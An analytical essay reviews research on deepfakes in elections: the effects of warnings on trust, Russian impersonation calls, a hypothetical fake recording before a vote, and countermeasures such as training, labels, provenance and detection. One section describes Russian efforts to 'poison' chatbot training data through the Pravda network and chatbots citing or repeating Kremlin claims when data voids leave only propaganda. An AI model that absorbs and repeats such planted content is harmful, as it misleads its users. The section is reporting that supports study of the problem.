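In the earlier study, an experiment titled *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain one of three versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. The full version shows that the comedian Jordan Peele is voicing Obama and includes a warning about such videos. The other two were short clips without the reveal. Across the whole sample, about one in six people believed that Obama made the remark, and about a third were unsure. Those who saw a clip without the reveal were more likely to be unsure, and people who were unsure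 had less trust in news on social media.

So the full video, which contained a warning, left people less uncertain than the clips without one. If anything, this counts against Łabuz and Nehring's claim. But as Twomey and colleagues point out, the experiment had no control group that saw no deepfake. The full video may also have made viewers more uncertain, only less so than the clips did. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is even weaker evidence, because the researchers could randomly assign the videos but not the uncertainty. People who already distrusted social media may have been more likely to answer that they didn't know.

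The study itself became an example of exaggerated alarm. Vaccari and Chadwick summarised it for the *Washington Post* in an article that also appears on the website Good Authority. Its title there, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, goes well beyond news on social media. Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, complained that the *Post* had changed their headline without asking and that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

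In the other study that Łabuz and Nehring cite, Twomey and colleagues looked at how people talked about deepfakes on Twitter during the invasion. They collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Putin" or "Ukraine". They removed duplicates, bare links to news stories and tweets that weren't in English, German or French, then read the remaining 1,231 and sorted them by theme.

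More tweets wrongly called real material fake (60) than correctly identified a deepfake (11). In 85 tweets, fear of deepfakes had undermined the writer's trust in footage of the war. In one genuine video, a flaw made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Many users took this as proof that he was ill or in hiding, and 21 tweets called the whole war a deepfake.

These striking examples of misplaced doubt show a pattern in public talk, but without a similar group of people who heard no warnings, the study can't show whether warnings or something else made these users suspicious. Some of them blamed "globalists" or a "deep state" and would probably have rejected the footage anyway. The researchers searched for the word "deepfake", so their data would not include someone who watched footage of the war and believed it. The 60 tweets make up about 5 per cent of those analysed,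 and an unknown but certainly much smaller share of everything people wrote about the war. The comparison of 60 with 11 is also less alarming than it looks, because there were few deepfakes to identify and a great many real videos to mistake for fakes.

Twomey and colleagues cite better evidence, which Łabuz and Nehring don't use. In an earlier experiment, measures meant to help people spot deepfakes did help, but also made participants 9 per cent worse at recognising real media. This is close to the effect Łabuz and Nehring describe, but the experiment tested how well people sort videos, not how much they trust the news generally. A 9 per cent drop is also far smaller than the collapse that would make the prediction of an apocalypse self-fulfilling.

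Ukraine's experience suggests that the content of a warning matters. On 2 March the government told people to expect a fake of a particular man saying a particular thing. This gave people who took the warning seriously a reason to doubt one video, but little reason to doubt other footage of the war. In 36 of the tweets that Twomey and colleagues studied, people treated deepfakes in the war as something they had expected. A warning that no video can be believed any more gives people a reason to doubt all of them. Łabuz and Nehring object mainly to this second kind of warning, and their argument would be stronger if they said so instead of referring to repeated warnings in general.

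### Russian operations, from prank calls to chatbots

Gehringer and colleagues report that Russian pranksters with alleged government ties have repeatedly made deepfake calls to German politicians. In 2023, Robert Habeck, then economy minister, talked for more than four minutes to Russian "comedians" posing as African politicians. By fooling just one person for a few minutes, such a call can embarrass a government and draw out unguarded remarks.

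It is often unclear whether reported deepfakes really are deepfakes. In June 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna said they had held video calls with someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Two pro-Putin comedians known as Vovan and Lexus claimed responsibility. Twomey and colleagues think the pair probably used clips from an old interview, or perhaps software that altered the lip movements. In 2021 the comedians had impersonated the Russian opposition politician Leonid Volkov using only make-up and careful camera angles. Calling every such trick a deepfake makes the technology seem more powerful and more common than it is. By their own standards, Łabuz and his co-authors should be more careful with the word here.

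They also call the use of memes to spread disinformation "memetic warfare", and their example is the mocking AI images of Argentina's 2023 campaign. An image of a candidate as a zombie can work even if nobody believes it, because it spreads contempt rather than a factual claim, and this makes it hard to counter with fact-checks. The Argentine campaign was a domestic affair, so it only illustrates a method that foreign governments could use.

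Łabuz's profile on the Polish technology site Spider's Web lists among his research interests "cognitive warfare", which means trying to gain an advantage over an adversary by influencing how people perceive, think and decide. His 2026 article for the site, whose title means "My chatbot Vladimir", describes how Russia is "poisoning" large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He argues that truth gets lost among worse information because it costs more to produce, and that AI has made contaminating the internet exceptionally simple and, unfortunately, effective. This extends his argument about cheap deepfakes to text. But propagandists can now write for the software that collects web pages instead of for human readers, and people may see the result only when a chatbot answers their question.

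The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items with the help of AI. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. In Polskie Radio's *Russian disinformation is poisoning AI tools, Polish official warns* (2026), the Polish foreign ministry's envoy on disinformation accuses Russia of flooding the internet so that language models will absorb its content. Mukhina's *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare* (2026) reports that the commander of Ukraine's drone forces gave a similar warning in October.

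Propaganda in an archive does not necessarily reach chatbots' answers, and measurements of how often it does differ. A 2025 *Washington Post* article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false Russian claims in a third of their answers on topics that Russia had targeted. *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in October 2025, found a much lower rate. Its researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to UTS (2025), 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

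The study attributes those references to "data voids", meaning gaps in credible information. If a user asks about an obscure story that a propaganda site has invented, a chatbot that searches the web may find only the propaganda and cite it, because reliable outlets have never mentioned the story. This can happen even if nobody has influenced the model's training. The flood of articles is still harmful, because those articles are what the chatbot finds, but the explanation suggests that publishing accurate information on neglected subjects would help.

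On this evidence, Łabuz is right that contaminating the web is easy, but his word "effective" is harder to defend if it means that chatbots usually repeat the propaganda. The study was small, and companies have updated their chatbots since then. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported that researchers were still finding such citations. But a chatbot may cite a source in order to reject it, so a count of citations can't replace a new count of false answers.

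## What Łabuz would do beyond passing laws

Łabuz expects law to limit the damage from deepfakes but not prevent it. In a 2025 interview with Help Net Security, *Political campaigns struggle to balance AI personalization and voter privacy*, he called rules for parties and candidates "a kind of protective barrier". He thinks law is not enough because people who spread disinformation ignore it, and because a democracy can't use censors to decide what is true, so some disinformation will pass as opinion or satire.

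Some American states punish the use of misleading synthetic media in the weeks before an election, but Łabuz says such rules work only with effective enforcement. An article from the Oxford Internet Institute warns that governments that overrate AI's effect on elections may pass sweeping rules that restrict free speech without making elections safer.

### Measures before, during and after a campaign

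Łabuz's fullest list of other measures, much of it about preparation, is in the 2024 paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Gehringer and colleagues found that established politicians in Germany seemed unprepared for deepfakes, and they want political and public institutions to have response plans ready before a fake appears. A plan saves time while a false claim is spreading because it settles in advance who should answer it.

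They also want dedicated institutions to report regularly on current disinformation campaigns and the deepfakes in them. These reports would help people recognise a false story when they see it, as Ukraine's warning did in March 2022. NASK, a Polish state research institute, already does something similar. It has published a forecast for 2027 and an analysis of five cases from 2026 in which Russian operations exploited security incidents in Poland to manipulate information.

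Politicians and the media would draw up codes of conduct limiting when a campaign may use AI. The codes would address harm from candidates' own use of AI, such as flattering avatars or endorsements from dead people. Łabuz doesn't expect much from them. In the 2025 interview he said they were worth considering, but that parties will explore any technology that gives them an advantage.

Gehringer and colleagues propose election training for candidates, officials, journalists, influencers and the public, as well as lessons in schools. The training is meant to stop people from believing and sharing fakes. Politicians need it too. During the German farmers' protests that began in late 2023, far-right politicians shared an AI-generated picture of hay bales piled in front of the Eiffel Tower.

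*Synthetic disinformation detection among German information elites* (Vief, Bösch and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of who needs training most. In autumn 2023 the researchers interviewed 41 people in politics, administration, business and the media who dealt with disinformation at work or knew the subject well. Only the media professionals consistently described checking material analytically, such as by consulting outside sources, instead of relying on intuition. One respondent expected to "just naturally notice" misleading information. The interviewees were probably better prepared than the general public, so most voters are likely to do worse.

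Gehringer and colleagues want "deep fake response units" with special resources in the last days of a campaign, to enforce existing law and the platforms' own rules while a correction can still reach voters. They don't specify who would run the units. This is a serious gap, because a government with the power to declare recordings fake could suppress a genuine one that embarrassed it.

Łabuz would also have governments and companies work together on better detection tools and make them more widely available. The police would learn to use them, so that everyone could identify harmful fakes sooner. Researchers would develop a method for measuring the effects of deepfakes. Their measurements could show which other measures are worth paying for.

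In their article on the 2023 elections, Łabuz and Nehring also call for better journalism about deepfakes, which they think few people recognise as a countermeasure. They want reporters to avoid apocalyptic language, and researchers and teachers to focus less on the technology and more on how people respond to it. For example, a school lesson might spend less time on spotting badly drawn hands and more on why people are keen to share a clip that humiliates a politician they dislike.

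An experiment by Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues gives some support to the case for restraint. They tested how 658 Dutch participants responded to differently framed news articles about generative AI and disinformation. Participants who read an alarming article became less trusting but no more uncertain. The researchers had expected it to make readers uncertain and send them to journalism for verified information. The experiment is better evidence than the two studies Łabuz and Nehring relied on, although it doesn't show what months of alarming coverage would do. In *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, von Sikorski and Hameleers also criticise both alarmist and dismissive accounts.

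Since 2024 Łabuz has focused more on how fakes spread. In the 2025 interview he said that countermeasures should target the whole "disinformation supply chain", especially the platforms that amplify content. He also suggested more fact-checking in the last days of a campaign. This would cost money, and American platforms had by then announced that they were withdrawing from fact-checking.

IFSH lists a 2026 article on memetic warfare that Łabuz wrote with Katarzyna Mika-Łabuz. Its subtitle mentions both legal approaches and "non-legal safeguards" in Poland. In the interview, Łabuz recommended looking beyond the content of such material to how it spreads, who spreads it and which states they have links to, all of which investigators can examine without deciding whether a joke is true.

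### A fake recording two days before the vote

Suppose that two days before an election, an anonymous account posts a recording in which a candidate seems to discuss buying votes. It is a deepfake, like the Slovak clip of 2023, but only the candidate and whoever made it can be sure of that.

With a response plan, the campaign already knows who will speak for it and which journalists to call, so the candidate can deny the recording within the hour. But a politician would also deny a real recording, so voters need to hear from someone independent of her too. In Taiwan in August 2023, someone sent the media a fake recording of Ko Wen-je, a presidential candidate. Ko and his party quickly rejected it, and the country's Investigation Bureau confirmed that it was fake. Ko had months until the election, but the candidate in this example has two days.

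Analysts can run detection software on Thursday but may still have no clear answer by Saturday, as with the disputed recording of the Indian politician Palanivel Thiagarajan. Checking ordinary evidence may be quicker. Journalists can ask where the candidate was at the time, whether the other person on the recording remembers the conversation, and where the file first appeared. Thursday is too late to start training journalists, but those trained earlier will know how to make these checks.

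Platforms could also act on Thursday if a response unit alerts them, but they may not agree to help. In late 2023, left-wing activists published a deepfake in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz seemed to call for a ban on the AfD. According to Gehringer and colleagues, the government exposed it and urged platforms to remove it, but popular platforms kept it online until a court ordered its deletion three months later.

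The number of people who hear the correction matters as much as its speed. Suppose 400,000 voters hear the recording, and 2 per cent of those who never hear the correction abandon the candidate. If the correction reaches half of them in time, she loses 4,000 votes. If it reaches nine in ten, she loses 800. Łabuz's emphasis on platforms makes sense here because a platform can show the correction to the accounts that played the recording, while a broadcaster can't know whether those people are watching.

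If the country restricts political reporting before a vote, the election authority must decide in advance whether the media may report that a recording is fake, because it will be too late to settle the question once the recording appears. A code of conduct won't stop an anonymous forger, but one in which rival parties promise not to share unverified recordings might help. The police and courts may find and punish the forger later, and researchers may eventually estimate the damage, but none of this can restore the candidate's lost votes before the result.

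The response unit also has to consider that the recording may be genuine. A candidate who had discussed buying votes would call it a fake, and if the unit believed her and had it removed, voters would not learn of a crime until after the election. It would be safer to ask platforms to stop recommending the recording while journalists check it, and to tell the public that it is unverified. That would still slow the spread of a genuine recording for a while, but people could find it and the platforms could easily reverse the decision.

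### What experts think works

Experts broadly agree that several kinds of measures can help, but they disagree about which should come first. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 54 specialists to rate five measures from 1 to 7. Government regulation averaged 5.24, digital watermarking 5.20, media literacy 5.07, enforcement by platforms 4.91 and technical detection 4.57. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much in a survey of this size.

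When the experts had to rank the measures, 30 per cent put regulation first and 15 per cent put it last. Media literacy was ranked first by 26 per cent and last by 24 per cent, or about 14 and 13 people. The average rank of every measure fell between 2.98 and 3.28, close to the 3 that complete disagreement would have produced.

These results fit Łabuz's preference for combining many measures, but they don't show where a government with a limited budget should start. They are also opinions, not measured effects. Only about 12 per cent of the people contacted took part, and nine in ten respondents were in Europe or North America.

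Experts also disagree about who should do the work. *On the same page*, a survey of academics, journalists and fact-checkers, found that fact-checkers assign significantly more responsibility to platforms, while academics assign more to news consumers. Łabuz wants both platforms and news consumers to act. The example above supports him, because even voters who are good at checking recordings need someone to publish the evidence in time.

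### Can training avoid general distrust?

Training can do harm if it teaches people to spot fakes but not to recognise genuine material, as in the experiment that Twomey and colleagues cited. Even the 9 per cent loss in recognising genuine clips found there can outweigh the gain in spotting fakes, because genuine clips are so much more common.

Suppose someone sees 1,000 clips, of which 20 are fake. Training raises the share of fakes she spots from 60 to 80 per cent, but lowers the share of genuine clips she accepts from 90 to 81 per cent. She now catches four more fakes and wrongly rejects about 88 more genuine clips. The training might still be worthwhile if those four fakes were very harmful, but counting only the fakes she caught would make the course look like a clear success.

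Some scepticism is useful. The Munich Security Conference listed voters' scepticism among the likely reasons AI did little damage in the 2024 elections, along with policy guardrails, industry norms and the technology's shortcomings. Training could teach people to apply that scepticism to a clip's source by asking who published it and whether a reliable outlet has confirmed it. This is closer to how the media professionals in the German interviews worked, and it gives people a way to accept genuine material as well as reject fakes.

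Loth and colleagues favour "psychological inoculation", a form of prebunking (warning people about falsehoods before they meet them). It exposes people to weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that they can recognise them later. Loth and colleagues cite evidence of lasting resistance to misinformation, but their survey didn't ask about inoculation and no respondent suggested it. Researchers also need to test whether people still believe true reports after inoculation, to know whether it avoids the problem of general distrust.

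The people who need help most are also hard to reach. A third of the experts said public-awareness tools mainly reach people who are already confident with technology. This is a good argument for Łabuz's proposal to teach the subject in schools, which reach children whether or not they are interested. Teaching it in schools does nothing for older voters, however.

### Do labels and detection work?

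The AI Act sets two labelling duties, according to an official reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. Companies whose AI systems generate content must mark it in a machine-readable form, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

Gehringer and colleagues doubt that labels are enough, but they don't name the studies they base this on. Their claim that people still share and believe labelled fakes could mean that labels have no effect, or only that they don't work on everyone. A label that stopped half the viewers from believing a fake would still be worth having. Many people watched the fake video of Hillary Clinton despite X's label, but that doesn't show how many believed it.

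The effect of a label probably depends on the kind of fake. A voter who learns from a label that a video of a candidate withdrawing is AI-generated has good reason to ignore the video. A label makes little difference to a mocking image that nobody took for a photograph. For a fabricated scandal, a fact-check may help more than a brief label because it can explain what is false and how we know. In Dan's experiment, fact-checks did limit the damage.

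A bigger weakness of labels is that forgers won't add them, though honest campaigns will. People who get used to seeing labels on AI content may even trust an unlabelled fake more.

Another approach is to mark genuine material. The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches to a file a cryptographically signed history of how it was recorded and edited. Loth and colleagues point out that the standard needs wide support from camera makers and platforms, and that people can defeat it by re-recording the material or removing the signed history. It would be most useful for official videos and less useful for the recording in the example above, since a genuine secret recording might well have no signed history either.

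Detection software has to keep up with every improvement in the software that makes fakes. Loth and colleagues call this a "perpetual arms race", and their experts rated detection lowest of the five measures, though 63 per cent gave it at least 5 out of 7. In the 2025 interview, Łabuz said that automated tools struggle with multiple languages, need current data and inevitably make errors, so people must supervise them. People can also notice things that software might miss. In Bulgaria, the media noticed that an error in the fake video of Prime Minister Denkov sounded like Russian intonation.

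Łabuz also mentions tools that track the spread of material that fact-checkers have already exposed. Finding copies of a known fake is easier than determining whether a new recording is genuine. In the example, if journalists had exposed the recording on Thursday, these tools could find reposted copies on Friday.

The proposal to make detection tools widely available is riskier. If a tool wrongly flags a genuine picture as fake, anyone can use the result to discredit the picture, as happened in the dispute over the Israeli government's photograph. Fact-checkers could use the tools with less risk if they treated a result as a reason to investigate further and published their other evidence with it.
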